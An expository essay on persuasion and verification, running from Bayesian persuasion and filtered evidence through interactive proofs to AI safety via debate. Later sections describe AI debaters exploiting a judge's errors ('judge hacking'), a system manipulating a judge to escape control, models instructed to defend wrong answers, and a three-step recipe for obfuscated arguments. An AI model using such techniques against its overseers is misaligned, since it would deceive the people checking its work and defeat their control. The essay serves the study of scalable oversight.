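An observer can protect herself by demanding stronger evidence. If the judge convicted only when guilt was at least 90 percent likely, the prosecutor's best investigation would still lead her to convict every guilty defendant, but fewer than 5 percent of innocent ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that if she could commit herself to acquitting whenever any doubt remained, he would have to give her conclusive evidence. This commitment would be hard to keep once he showed her a defendant who was 80 percent likely to be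 guilty. It would also be a bad policy if conclusive evidence didn't exist, because she would then acquit everyone.

The second bound holds even if the observer's prior is wrong. Suppose she gives each claim of some kind a 1 percent chance of being true, but half of them are true. A persuader who knows this can expect to raise about half of them to her 90 percent threshold, far more than the 1.1 percent she expects. But the extra successes are all true claims, and a false one still reaches the threshold no more than once in about 890 attempts. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, by Alonso and Câmara, studies persuaders and observers who start from different priors.

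The bound does require the observer to understand how the persuader's messages are generated and to respond to them rationally, a condition that Kamenica (2019) states in a survey of the theory. Some real cases suggest that observers don't meet this condition. In one version of the model, a lobbyist pays for a study to influence a rational politician, and his best choice is almost always either a study that reveals everything or no study. Yet industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that the audience may not be fully rational, though the lobbyist may also be unable to commit to honest reporting, or may have different aims from those in their example.

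### True statements, chosen by someone else

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a "clever arguer" hired to sell you a box that may contain a diamond. The law forbids him to lie, but he can leave facts out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds really are more likely to have one. With enough facts to choose from, he can make you believe whatever his client wants if you update on each fact as though you had found it yourself. In *The Bottom Line*, an earlier essay in the same series, the arguer's written conclusion is "evidence only of which owner paid the higher bid".

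Yudkowsky's answer is to update on this speaker's choice to say something as well as on what he said. In his example, a coin is equally likely to favour heads two to one or tails two to one. Someone tosses it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses came up heads. If he decided in advance to report on those three tosses, his report raises the probability that the coin favours heads from 1/2 to 8/9. If he reports every head and leaves out every tail, the other seven tosses were tails, and the same report lowers the probability to 1/17.

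With more tosses, a persuader can select its way to almost any result. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin 100 times, and a persuader shows an observer ten of the heads. Her prior is 10 percent that the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, and otherwise she thinks it is fair. A head is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 times as likely from the biased coin, and a tail is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 times as likely. Her credence afterwards depends on how she thinks the tosses reached her:

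| What she sees | How much likelier this is if the coin is biased | Her credence in the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Ten heads, which she takes for ordinary tosses | 1.4¹⁰, or about 29 times | 76% |
| Ten heads, which she knows the persuader picked and would have picked from either coin | About equally likely | 10% |
| Five heads in ten tosses that she draws at random herself | 1.4⁵ × 0.6⁵, or about 0.42 times | 4% |

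In the first case, the ceiling no longer applies to her. If an observer knew the selection rule, her belief in a false claim could rise from 10 to 76 percent at most about 3.5 percent of the time. Here that happens almost every time, because 100 tosses of a fair coin almost always include ten heads. The evidence is genuine, and her only mistake is about how it was selected.

Even a little suspicion makes the observer much harder to move. Suppose she thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the persuader picked the tosses. Ten heads in a row would be so unlikely otherwise that she now thinks he probably did, and her credence in the bias rises to only 28 percent instead of 76.

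A more skilful persuader would avoid such a suspicious sample. It could show her 50 of the tosses, 35 heads and 15 tails, which is what a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time would tend to produce. An observer who took these for ordinary tosses would move to 87 percent and would see nothing suspicious in the sample itself. Intelligence matters again here because it lets the persuader work out what an honest sample would look like.

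She is in a much better position if she knows how many tosses there were and that the persuader will show her every head. Suppose it shows them one at a time. Her credence barely moves for the first 40 or so, since either coin would usually produce that many, and has risen to about 17 percent when the fiftieth appears. If the persuader then stops, she knows that the other 50 tosses were tails, and her credence falls to about one in 55,000. Yudkowsky describes the same pattern in a comment under his essay, where an observer's credence rises while the clever arguer keeps producing points, then drops sharply when he reaches his "Therefore".

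This is hard to apply outside such tidy examples, because people rarely know the selection rule. The economist Robin Hanson, commenting on the essay, says we really want to know which filters doctors, lawyers, parents and others typically apply. Yudkowsky also warns against using selection as an excuse to dismiss every unwelcome argument. The blue stamp is still evidence, and if you already know a subject well, hearing the other side's case gives you no reason to assume that more evidence exists for your own.

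### When the persuader supplies the explanation

A persuader may be able to mislead an observer without hiding anything. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, consider observers who have all the data but are unsure what it means. The persuader offers a "model", an account of how the data came about, and the observer adopts it if it explains the data better than the account she already has.

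A model's fit is the probability it gives to the observed data, averaged over the observer's prior beliefs. If her prior credence in a claim is *p*, then by Bayes' rule her credence after adopting the model is *p* times the probability of the data if the claim is true, divided by the fit. Since no probability exceeds 1, her new credence can't be higher than *p* divided by the fit. The persuader therefore faces a trade-off, because the better a model fits, the less it can move her.

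This protects her only if her own explanation fits well. Suppose ten tosses of a casino's coin produce an ordinary-looking sequence of heads and tails. If the coin is fair, the probability of that exact sequence is 1/1024. The observer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a secret group controls the casino. A persuader tells her that such a group would certainly have produced this exact sequence, as a signal to its members, and that without the group the tosses would have been fair. This account has a fit of about 0.011, about eleven times that of her own explanation. If she adopts it, her credence in the secret group rises from 1 to 91 percent.

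Her mistake is letting the persuader write the theory after seeing the tosses. A fully rational observer would ask how likely she thought it was, before the tosses, that a secret group would choose this sequence out of 1,024. If she had no reason to favour any sequence, her probability stays at 1 percent.

A rival persuader could return her credence to 1 percent by telling her that the coin was bound to produce this sequence whoever ran the casino. She would adopt his account because it fits the data perfectly. But he could do the same with evidence that ought to change her mind. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that competition between persuaders tends to neutralise the data in this way, because it favours explanations that fit the data so well that they leave observers' beliefs unchanged. They also find that a persuader facing several observers is more effective when he can give each one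 a private, tailored account.

The persuader doesn't need to know what the observer will see. Aina, in *Tailored Stories*, studies persuaders who offer interpretations in advance. Before an election, for example, a candidate might tell his supporters that a win would prove he is popular, and that a loss would prove his opponents feared his popularity enough to rig the count. A supporter who adopts whichever story fits the result becomes more confident that he is popular either way. Her posteriors then average to more than her prior, which is impossible for the observer in the derivation above.

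Listening to a persuader can also leave people worse off. In the *Online Appendix* to their paper, Schwartzstein and Sunderam divide the effect of persuasion on the observer into two parts. The first is what she would gain by replacing her own model with the true one. The second is the effect of getting the persuader's model instead of the true one, which can't help her on average and may outweigh the gain. The judge faces no such loss because she already knows what the prosecutor's results mean.

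### When the observer can't work out what follows

So far we have assumed that the observer can calculate all the consequences of what she knows, which nobody can do in practice. *Bayesian persuasion*, a LessWrong discussion started by an economist interested in persuasive AI, includes the objection that in most real cases it would be practically impossible even to define the set of possible states of the world.

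A persuader can also exploit an observer's limited computation, even if it states only proven theorems. Suppose the observer is 50 percent confident that a certain computer program never crashes and 50 percent confident that a particular equation has a solution. She sees no connection between the two, so she considers all four combinations equally likely. The persuader then proves to her that if the program never crashes, the equation has no solution. This rules out one combination. The program never crashes in only one of the remaining three, so her credence that it never crashes falls to 1/3.

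A second theorem of the same kind, about an unrelated equation, lowers her credence to 1/5, since each theorem halves the odds. After four such theorems, her credence is about 6 percent. The persuader could instead have proved that if the program *does* crash, some equation has no solution. Each theorem like this doubles the odds, so four of them would have raised her credence to 94 percent.

If she heard all eight theorems, in any order, she would end up back at 50 percent. But if she has to decide after four, or if the persuader can always find more of the kind it wants, the order determines what she believes. An observer with unlimited computing power would already have known all eight, so hearing them would not have moved her.

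She could try to treat the theorems as selected evidence, like the ten heads. If the persuader could have found four theorems that lower her credence whether or not the program crashes, she should ignore them. With the coin, she could work out how many heads the persuader would have had to choose from in either case. Here she would have to know which theorems a much better mathematician could have proved, and she can't calculate that. Demski's *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* argues that the standard Bayesian treatment of filtered evidence faces a mathematical obstacle. It connects this obstacle with earlier work on "trolling" mathematicians, in which someone manipulates a reasoner's beliefs by choosing which proofs to show it.

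## How much protection does a limited ability to check give?

The observers in the economists' models had only the persuader's word to go on. In practice, people can usually check something, even if it's only whether a document is genuine, and some checks that need no expertise protect them very well.

### When the persuader can hide evidence but not forge it

Suppose a laboratory has tested the contractor's bridge and given it a score from 1 to 10, with all ten scores equally likely. The town official sets the bridge's weight limit according to the score she expects, and the contractor wants the highest possible limit. As before, he can't forge the laboratory's certificate, but he can withhold it.

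If contractors who scored 6 or more show their certificates and the others say nothing, silence means a score between 1 and 5, so the official sets the limit for a 3. A contractor with a 4 or 5 would then do better by showing his certificate. Once these contractors do so, silence means 1, 2 or 3, and she sets the limit for a 2. This gives the contractor with a 3 a reason to show his certificate, and then the one with a 2. Only a contractor with a 1 has nothing to gain, so this process, which economists call *unravelling*, lets the official read silence as a 1.

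Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a general version for a salesman who can report or conceal any fact about his product but can't misreport one. Since the salesman could always reveal everything, whatever he reports must leave the buyer's estimate of the product at least as high as it would be if she knew all the facts. But a rational buyer's estimates must be right on average, just as the judge's posteriors had to average out to her prior, so if none is too low, none can be too high. The salesman therefore discloses everything that matters to her decision, however clever he is. Milgrom credits essentially the same argument to Sanford Grossman.

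For this, the official needs to know what evidence the contractor has and which results would be good news, but she doesn't need to know any engineering. Milgrom points out that his buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which is a strong assumption.

Suppose instead that the laboratory tested only half of all bridges, chosen at random, and the official can't find out which. Scores now run from 0 to 100. A contractor with a bad score can stay silent and pass for untested. In equilibrium, everyone with a score below about 41 does this, and the official treats all silent contractors as if they had scored about 41. A contractor who scored 5 gains a lot from this, at the expense of contractors whose bridges really weren't tested.

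Contractors may also have other reasons for silence. A seller might keep quiet because the buyer would use the information to drive a harder bargain. Each additional innocent explanation reduces what the official can conclude from silence.

Unravelling also requires the observer to have time to examine all the evidence. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. The salesman shows her the most favourable ones, and she assumes that the rest are no better than the worst she has seen. She isn't fooled, but she may learn very little. If the official can read only ten of the contractor's 400 weld reports, almost any contractor could find ten good ones to show. A more capable persuader makes this problem worse because it can produce genuine material much faster than the observer can read it.

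### Checking one item

The official would be better off if she could find out some facts for herself. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a listener who can find out exactly one fact.

In their main example, a worker tells an employer how well he did in two earlier jobs. His performance in each is a number between 0 and 1, with all combinations equally likely, and the employer wants to hire him if the two numbers add up to at least 1. She has time to interview only one of his previous bosses, who will tell her the truth.

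If she ignores the worker and always calls the first boss, her best rule is to hire him if that score is at least 1/2, and she makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time. She can do better by letting him choose which boss she calls, but only if she raises her standard. If she hired anyone who could show one score of at least 1/2, she would still be wrong a quarter of the time, always by hiring people she shouldn't. With a threshold of 2/3, her error rate falls to 1/6, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule does better. All applicants want the job, so their assurances are uninformative, but only some can name a boss who will confirm a high score.

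Even the best rule lets in two out of nine unsuitable applicants. Glazer and Rubinstein show that some errors like this are unavoidable. Suppose the employer wants only people who did well in both jobs. Anything such a person tells her could also be said by someone who did well in only one. If she checks the first job, the person who did well only in that job gets through, and if she checks the second, the person who did well only in the second does. If she refuses all three, she loses the good applicant. Under any rule, her chances of error with these three people add up to at least 1.

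Choosing at random which item to check can help. Suppose a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other about the time of a crime, and the judge can question only one of them. The judge asks the lawyer what each witness said, then tosses a coin to decide which one to question, and accepts the claim only if that witness's account matches the lawyer's description. If the two accounts agree, the lawyer must misdescribe at least one of them to claim a contradiction, so the judge has at least a 50% chance of catching him.

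She then decides wrongly in 5 cases out of 100 on average, compared with 9 under the best rule that doesn't involve chance. But the witnesses agree in only 10 of the 100 cases, and she is wrong in half of those, which is a false acceptance rate of 50 percent.

The possibility of being checked can also change what a persuader says. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) models a persuader who addresses many people at once, each of whom can verify the message with some effort. When checking becomes easier, the persuader's best message becomes less informative, because messages that push beliefs to extremes lead more people to check. This reverses the usual result for a single listener.

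### Answers that are hard to find and easy to check

Finding the factors of 8051 by dividing it by each prime number in turn takes 23 attempts, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8051 takes one multiplication. Anyone who does that multiplication can be sure that 8051 isn't prime, whatever they think of the person who supplied the factors. For suitably chosen numbers with hundreds of digits, nobody has published a method that would let ordinary computers find the factors in a reasonable time, but those computers can still check an answer almost instantly.

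The two factors are a *certificate*, a message that makes a true claim easy to check and that doesn't exist if the claim is false. Even a persuader of unlimited intelligence can't find two smaller factors of a prime number, because there aren't any. In complexity theory, NP is the class of claims with certificates that an observer can check in a reasonable time. "Reasonable" means that the time grows at most as a fixed power of the claim's length, so it doesn't, for example, double with every extra digit. These claims are a clear exception to the argument in the *Charmides*, since the observer can judge an answer that she could never have found.

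Many claims have no known certificate of this kind. Suppose a couple want to seat 200 wedding guests so that no two enemies share a table. If a planner says it can be done, she can prove it by showing them a seating plan. If she says it's impossible, she may have ruled out every arrangement, but nobody knows a general way to turn that work into a proof the couple could check in an afternoon.

### Asking questions the persuader can't prepare for

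A colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him. His friend claims that one is red and the other green. The man puts the balls behind his back, secretly tosses a coin, and swaps them if it lands heads. Then he shows her the balls again and asks whether he swapped them.

If the balls differ in colour, she can answer correctly every time. If they are identical, she can only guess, with a 50 percent chance of being right each time. The chance that she guesses right 20 times in a row is 1/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. If he started out thinking it only 1 percent likely that the balls differ, 20 correct answers should make him about 99.99 percent sure that they do.

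Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) developed a general theory of such tests in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*. The persuader, whom they call the prover, may have unlimited computing power. The observer, or verifier, has only a reasonable amount of time but can make random choices by tossing a coin. They call the exchange an *interactive proof* if an honest prover almost always convinces the verifier of a true claim (completeness) and no prover has more than a tiny chance of convincing the verifier of a false one (soundness).

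Their first example works like the colour test. If you divide 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36 by 7, the remainders are always 1, 2 or 4, so no square leaves a remainder of 3. If you replace the 7 with a number hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a fast general way to tell which remainders squares can leave without knowing the number's factors. But a prover who can tell can convince someone who can't. Suppose the prover claims that no square leaves the remainder *y*. The verifier squares a secret random number, tosses a coin to decide whether to multiply the result by *y*, and sends only the remainder. In the example with 7, if *y* is 3, the plain squares give 1, 2 or 4 and the multiplied ones give 3, 5 or 6, so the prover can tell which kind it received. If *y* is 2, the claim is false and both kinds give 1, 2 or 4, so the prover has to guess.

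The verifier may learn very little from such an exchange. The colour-blind man still can't tell the balls apart, and he knew the right answer to each question before he asked it. Goldwasser and colleagues call a proof *zero-knowledge* if it reveals nothing except that the claim is true, even to a verifier who tries to find out more. Socrates worried about jurors who reach the correct verdict without knowledge, but here a verifier who learns nothing else is still very well protected against error.

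It wasn't obvious how many claims could have proofs like this. *Lecture Notes 22*, from a university course, lists results from 1987 which suggested that interactive proofs might not be much more powerful than certificates. In December 1989, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan showed that interactive proofs could settle very hard counting problems, and within two weeks Adi Shamir had a stronger result. His paper *IP = PSPACE* (1992) proves that interactive proofs exist for exactly the claims a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would need longer than the age of the universe.

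A persuader might claim that the first player in some chess-like game can force a win within 200 moves. It could play against the observer and win every time, but this would show only that she can't beat it. Shamir's theorem implies that a series of questions would let her confirm that nobody can beat it.

A small example shows how the method for counting problems works. An alarm sounds if at least one of two switches is on. Let *x* be 1 if the first switch is on and 0 if it is off, and let *y* be the same for the second. Then *x* + *y* − *xy* equals 1 if the alarm sounds and 0 if it doesn't, so its sum over all four settings is the number of settings that set off the alarm. The correct answer is 3, but the persuader claims 4.

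1. The observer asks for a straight-line formula that gives the subtotal for each value of *x*. The true formula is *x* + 1, which gives 1 and 2. To reach a total of 4, the persuader has to supply a different one, such as 2*x* + 1, which gives 1 and 3.
2. She picks a random whole number from 0 to 100 as the value of *x*, even though a switch has no such setting. Suppose she picks 10. The persuader's formula gives 21 and the true one gives 11. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the chance of picking a number where they agree is at most 1 in 101.
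3. The persuader now has to defend the 21. It supplies another straight-line formula, this time for *y*, with *x* fixed at 10. She checks that the two values add up to 21, then picks a random number for *y*. This time she compares the result with *x* + *y* − *xy*, which she can calculate herself.

The persuader succeeds with the false total only if one of the observer's two random numbers falls where the lines cross, which has at most about a 2 percent chance of happening. With 100 switches there would be about 10³⁰ settings, but the observer would need only 100 rounds, and she could keep the chance of being fooled small by picking her numbers from a larger range.

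The persuader's mathematical ability doesn't affect this calculation, because it has to commit to each formula before it sees the observer's next random number. For the same reason, it gains nothing from practising on a copy of her in private. Repeated attempts still help it, but she can make up for them by asking a few more questions. If the colour-blind man asked 40 questions instead of 20, a persuader that made a million attempts would have only about a one in a million chance of ever succeeding.

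### When the person checking makes mistakes

These theorems assume that the verifier carries out every check without error. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out how much of the guarantees remains when a person does the checking.

In the running example, an AI system draws up a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists all the requirements, for instance that two sessions with the same speaker don't overlap. She draws one at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. She accepts the schedule after enough checks pass, and rejects it if any check fails or she runs out of time first.

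Two numbers describe each round. The first, *q*, is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a check that she carries out correctly. The second, *c*, is a lower limit on the chance that she does carry it out correctly. If she might pass anything when she slips, a false claim gets through the round with a probability of at most:

1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

She keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each pass she divides it by this probability, and she accepts the schedule once the score reaches 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the rate of false acceptance she will tolerate. For a rate of 5 percent, she needs a score of 20.

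The first theorem is that the observer accepts a false claim with probability at most *δ*, however the AI adapts its answers. If the claim is false, her score behaves like a gambler's money in a game that is fair at best. Someone who starts such a game with £1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20.

The second theorem concerns true claims and uses a third number, *a*, the chance that an honest AI gives her what she needs for the check. The probability that she accepts a true claim is at least *a* × *c* for one round, and at least the product of these values over all the rounds she needs. Each extra check therefore makes a false claim less likely to survive, but also gives her another chance to reject a true one.

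Suppose the schedule has 20 requirements and violates one of them. Each random check has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the violation, so after 59 checks the chance of missing it is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent. Now suppose the organiser wrongly fails a sound item 1 percent of the time. A schedule with no conflicts then passes all 59 checks with a probability of only 0.99⁵⁹, or about 55 percent:

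| Checks | Chance of never drawing the violated requirement | Chance that a correct schedule passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 random draws | 60% | 90% |
| 20 random draws | 36% | 82% |
| 40 random draws | 13% | 67% |
| 59 random draws | 4.8% | 55% |
| Each of the 20 requirements once | 0% | 82% |

If she also overlooks 1 percent of the violations she draws, she needs 60 checks instead of 59, so this kind of error matters much less here.

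The last row of the table shows that random draws are a poor method for a list this short. She could check every requirement once with about a third of the work, and she would reject far fewer good schedules. Random draws do poorly here because the false claim is wrong in only one place. In the alarm example, however, a false total forces the persuader to use a formula that is wrong almost everywhere, so checking it at one random number will probably expose the error.

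She could also check any failed item a second time. If her errors are independent, she would wrongly fail a sound item both times in only 1 of 10,000 cases, and a correct schedule would pass 59 random checks about 99 percent of the time. But a second look won't help if she has misunderstood the requirement, and it gives the AI a chance to talk her out of a correct objection.

Longer lists are much harder to check. Zhang and colleagues consider a list of 100 requirements and an organiser who carries out 90 percent of checks correctly but can make only 20. She would need 332 passes to accept a schedule, so she rejects every schedule, including good ones.

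A tired or hurried person makes more mistakes, which Zhang and colleagues represent with a simple model:

*c* = *f*(effort, expertise) × exp(−load / *r*(expertise))

Here *load* is the amount of material the person must read and keep in mind for one check. Both *f* and *r* rise with expertise, and *f* also rises with effort. If the organiser has a fixed amount of effort available, adding checks leaves less effort for each one. Splitting a review into smaller checks therefore helps only if each check is easy enough to make up for the reduced effort and the additional chances to fail.

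They illustrate this with an AI's answer to a multiplication of two 20-by-20 matrices (tables of numbers). The reviewer wants to accept a wrong answer at most 5 percent of the time and a right one at least 90 percent of the time. She could redo the whole multiplication, or she could use a shortcut called Freivalds' check, in which she multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compares the results. A wrong answer passes this check at most half the time.

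Five shortcut checks meet both targets: they accept a wrong answer at most 3.3 percent of the time and a right answer at least 91 percent of the time. With the same total effort, the full multiplication is only guaranteed to keep false acceptance to 6.2 percent or less, which misses the target. Four checks would accept too many wrong answers, and six aren't guaranteed under the model to accept enough right ones. But these figures depend on assumptions about how demanding each task is. If the full multiplication were half as demanding as Zhang and colleagues assume, it would also meet both targets.

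Nobody has measured *c* for human reviewers in this setting. An average success rate wouldn't be enough, because the limit has to hold against an AI that gives accurate answers but presents them as confusingly as it can. Persuasive skill matters again here because it may lower *c*, even though it can't change *q*.

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one AI model questions another without any prescribed checks. These show how acceptance can become uninformative when the questions are too hard, though they don't test the theorems. The researchers told Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 to defend a wrong answer to each of 198 difficult science questions, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 accepted 12 of those answers. When Sonnet was told to argue more strategically, Haiku accepted 18, a difference that chance could explain. On a harder set of questions, where Sonnet was trying to answer correctly,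 Haiku was, if anything, slightly more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one. It accepted 134 of Sonnet's 417 wrong first answers without revision, and 24 of its 96 right ones.

### What the guarantees need

The observer first needs a precise claim, and it has to be the one she cares about. The colour-blind man's test shows that his friend can tell the balls apart, but she could do that by a scratch on one ball rather than by colour. A contractor who can't get a false claim past the official might persuade her to check a different claim, such as whether the bridge meets a standard meant for lighter lorries. Soundness doesn't protect her against this, because the claim she checks may well be true.

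She also needs a way to split the claim into parts she can check. The organiser writes her list of requirements before the AI says anything, since an AI that supplied the list could leave out the one that fails. She may want to follow up suspicious answers during the conversation, but the AI can influence what looks suspicious. Zhang and colleagues therefore reserve a fixed share of the questions for random draws and count only the protection from those. If half of her questions are random, the schedule with 20 requirements needs 119 passes instead of 59, even if she makes no mistakes. The AI also mustn't be able to tell which questions are random.

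Finally, she needs trusted evidence to compare the answers with. In purely mathematical problems, her own calculations are enough. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) considers claims that also depend on human judgement or a large database, such as whether a lawyer would accept every clause of a long contract drafted by an AI. It cites a proof that no interactive proof with a single prover can work efficiently for all such claims. If one bad clause would ruin the contract, the lawyer may have to read every clause.

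But Chen and colleagues do construct protocols for claims that would stay true even if a small share of the judgements changed. Suppose the contract counts as bad only if at least 5 percent of its clauses are bad. If it is bad, 59 clauses chosen at random will include a bad one more than 95 percent of the time, however long the contract is. Chen and colleagues argue that conclusions based on human judgement ought to have this tolerance anyway, because people make mistakes. When a conclusion lacks it, rephrasing the question or taking the majority answer from several people may add it.

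Some of these protocols are sound against any persuader. Others protect the lawyer only against a persuader with limited computing power, which is less reassuring when the persuader is far more capable than anyone who studied the protocol. Another approach is to add a second AI that argues the other side. For some claims, such as whether an old friend is secretly disloyal, there may be no trusted evidence, so the observer has to judge an argument she can't test.

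## Can an opposing advocate make up for a judge's weak checking?

Courts rarely expect jurors to investigate a case themselves. Each side attacks the other's evidence, and the jurors decide between them. An opponent might protect a weaker observer in the same way, by pointing out faults in a persuader's case that she couldn't find herself.

### Rivals who can't forge evidence

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. It assumes that the parties can withhold evidence but can't forge it. A sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may not need competition, because she can treat silence as bad news, as the town official did with the missing certificates. If she is naive, competition can make up for that, but only under certain conditions,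 such as when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

The earlier coin example shows why. A persuader picked ten heads from 100 tosses of a fair coin, and an observer who took them for ordinary tosses became 76 percent confident that the coin favoured heads. A rival who wanted her to think the coin was fair would show her tails. Each head raises her confidence and each tail lowers it, so neither advocate has a reason to stop until she has seen all 50 heads and all 50 tails. The probability she gives to the coin favouring heads then falls to about one in 55,000, and she reaches the right conclusion without asking how anyone selected the tosses.

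An opposing advocate can make up for a judge's weak checking only if somebody wants her to know the truth. Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition is that, for every possible state of the world, at least one party wants that state known. If two rival contractors both use the same weak steel, each will point out the other's bad welds, but neither will mention the steel. The advocate must also have the evidence. According to the encyclopaedia article *Paul Milgrom*, the argument applies to lawsuits only if both sides are equally well informed and can produce verifiable evidence of the truth.

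The observer also has to take in everything they show her. Suppose she has time for only 20 tosses and allows each side ten. She sees ten heads and ten tails, and her credence falls from 10 percent to about 2 percent. But even if the coin favoured heads, the rival would almost always have had ten tails to show, so she would end up at 2 percent whichever coin it was.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game for judges who can't read everything. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum. The developers train the systems on the results of many such games, hoping that honest argument is the best way to win. Once trained, a system can answer questions without a debate.

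In one of their examples, a traveller asks where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each debater picks the objection that matters most rather than listing every advantage of either place, so the judge follows a single line of argument instead of an enormous tree of points and replies.

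The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question, but they also prove a theorem about an idealised version. Suppose the judge is a computer program that can check a claim in a reasonable time. With one persuader and one message, the judge can settle claims that have certificates, such as the factors of 8051. If an opponent may reply, the judge can settle claims of the form "some message survives every possible reply". Each further round adds another layer. If the number of rounds can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, perfect play by both sides settles every question in PSPACE. Shamir showed that a single persuader can prove claims in the same class to a questioner who tosses coins.

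An opposing advocate becomes useful when some steps depend on human judgement, because no proof with a single persuader can work efficiently for all such claims. In the alarm example, the observer tested a formula by setting a switch to 10, but she can't test a lawyer's judgement the same way, by asking about a clause that doesn't exist. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) show in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that two competing persuaders can overcome this limit.

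### Finding one false payment among 1,024

Suppose a town made 1,024 payments last year. Alice says they add up to £600,000, but the true total is £599,000. The judge has time to look at only one receipt.

1. Alice states the totals for the first 512 payments and the last 512, say £290,000 and £310,000. The judge checks that they add up to £600,000.
2. Since the overall total is wrong, at least one of these must be wrong too. Bob has added up the receipts and knows that the second should be £309,000, so he disputes that one.
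3. Alice splits the disputed 512 payments into two groups of 256 and gives a total for each. Bob again picks a wrong one.
4. After ten halvings, a single payment remains. Alice says it was £1,450. The judge looks at the receipt, which says £450, and Bob wins.

The judge has done ten additions and read one receipt. If she had instead read 11 receipts at random, she would have had only about a 1 percent chance of finding the false one. A debate over a ledger with about a million payments would take only 20 halvings. If Alice had told the truth, Bob couldn't have won, because every branch would have led to a correct receipt.

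Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below a very large limit. Alice states how many there are in each half of the range, and Bob picks a half. They repeat this until one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

The method works only if Bob knows at every step which half contains the error. If he picks a half that Alice has added up correctly, she can tell the truth from then on and win. If he guesses at each step, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false payment. The judge must also be right about the last receipt, and the receipt must be trusted evidence. As Irving and colleagues note, two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin.

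### When the judge gets the last question wrong

Suppose the judge always misreads one smudged receipt for £100 as £700. Alice can overstate the total by £600 and attribute the whole excess to that receipt. Bob's correct objections lead the judge to the receipt, and the judge misreads it and rules for Alice. If Alice gives the true total instead, Bob can steer the debate to the same receipt and win.

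Debaters who know about the smudge therefore do best by defending the wrong total. The theorem guarantees the answer the judge would have reached by checking every step herself, including any mistakes she would have made. Debate is very good at finding a single error by the persuader, but for the same reason debaters can exploit a single error by the judge, which is a form of judge hacking.

Random slips are much less serious. If each of three judges misreads a receipt 5 percent of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only about 0.7 percent of the time. Irving and colleagues suggest taking majority votes, training judges, and learning which questions judges can't judge well. But a majority doesn't help if all three judges misread the same smudge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can still work when the judge gives wrong answers to a subset of questions.

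People may also favour arguments whose conclusions they already believe (*belief bias*). If Alice opens with a popular falsehood, Bob may have to rebut it with premises that the judge won't accept. The judge may also not understand the words in the last question. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long. The debate comes down to whether one statement follows from three others, all about a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. She might still see that the inference is valid, just as anyone can see that if all wugs are daxes and Tom is a wug, then Tom is a dax. They expect this example to leave readers uneasy, and they don't claim to know how reliably people could judge such inferences.

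Many conclusions rest on many pieces of weak evidence rather than a chain of steps. A debater can summarise the evidence in one judgement and let the opponent challenge any part of it. This works when the parts can be summed, as payments can, but it is unclear whether it works in general.

A powerful system might also try to manipulate the judge directly. Irving and colleagues share Caplan's doubt that one short sentence could do this, so they would keep statements short and let the opponent expose any attempt before it succeeds. But they acknowledge that a single successful attempt might let the system escape control.

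### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

The other assumption was that Bob can find the error. In the ledger he only has to do some addition, but in harder cases he may know that Alice is wrong without being able to say where. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this happened repeatedly when they tested debate with human debaters and judges.

Their simplest example concerns a 617-digit number known as RSA-2048. Bob can use a test to prove that it has smaller factors without finding them. Alice claims it has none. She picks a number *X* and argues that there is no smallest factor below *X* and none at *X* or above. One of these claims must be false, but Bob doesn't know which. If he always knew, he could halve the range each time and find the factor after about a thousand rounds, but nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to find it.

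So Bob can say only that one of Alice's claims must be wrong, and Alice can say the same about his proof. Suppose the judge sees two arguments of 1,000 steps each, one sound and the other with a single bad step. A step picked at random from the flawed argument has a 99.9 percent chance of being correct. The judge would have to check 950 of its steps to have a 95 percent chance of finding the bad one. Barnes and Christiano call the flawed kind an *obfuscated argument*.

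They admit that the factoring example is too easy to spot. Bob could explain to the judge that factors are hard to find, so the lack of a visible error in Alice's argument means little, whereas an error in his own proof would be much easier to find. But they say that, as far as they can tell, someone could build obfuscated arguments that look just like honest ones for all the physics questions they were studying. Their recipe is roughly this:

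1. Start with an answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Find a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if it is wrong.
3. Make sure it sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that it would support your answer if true.
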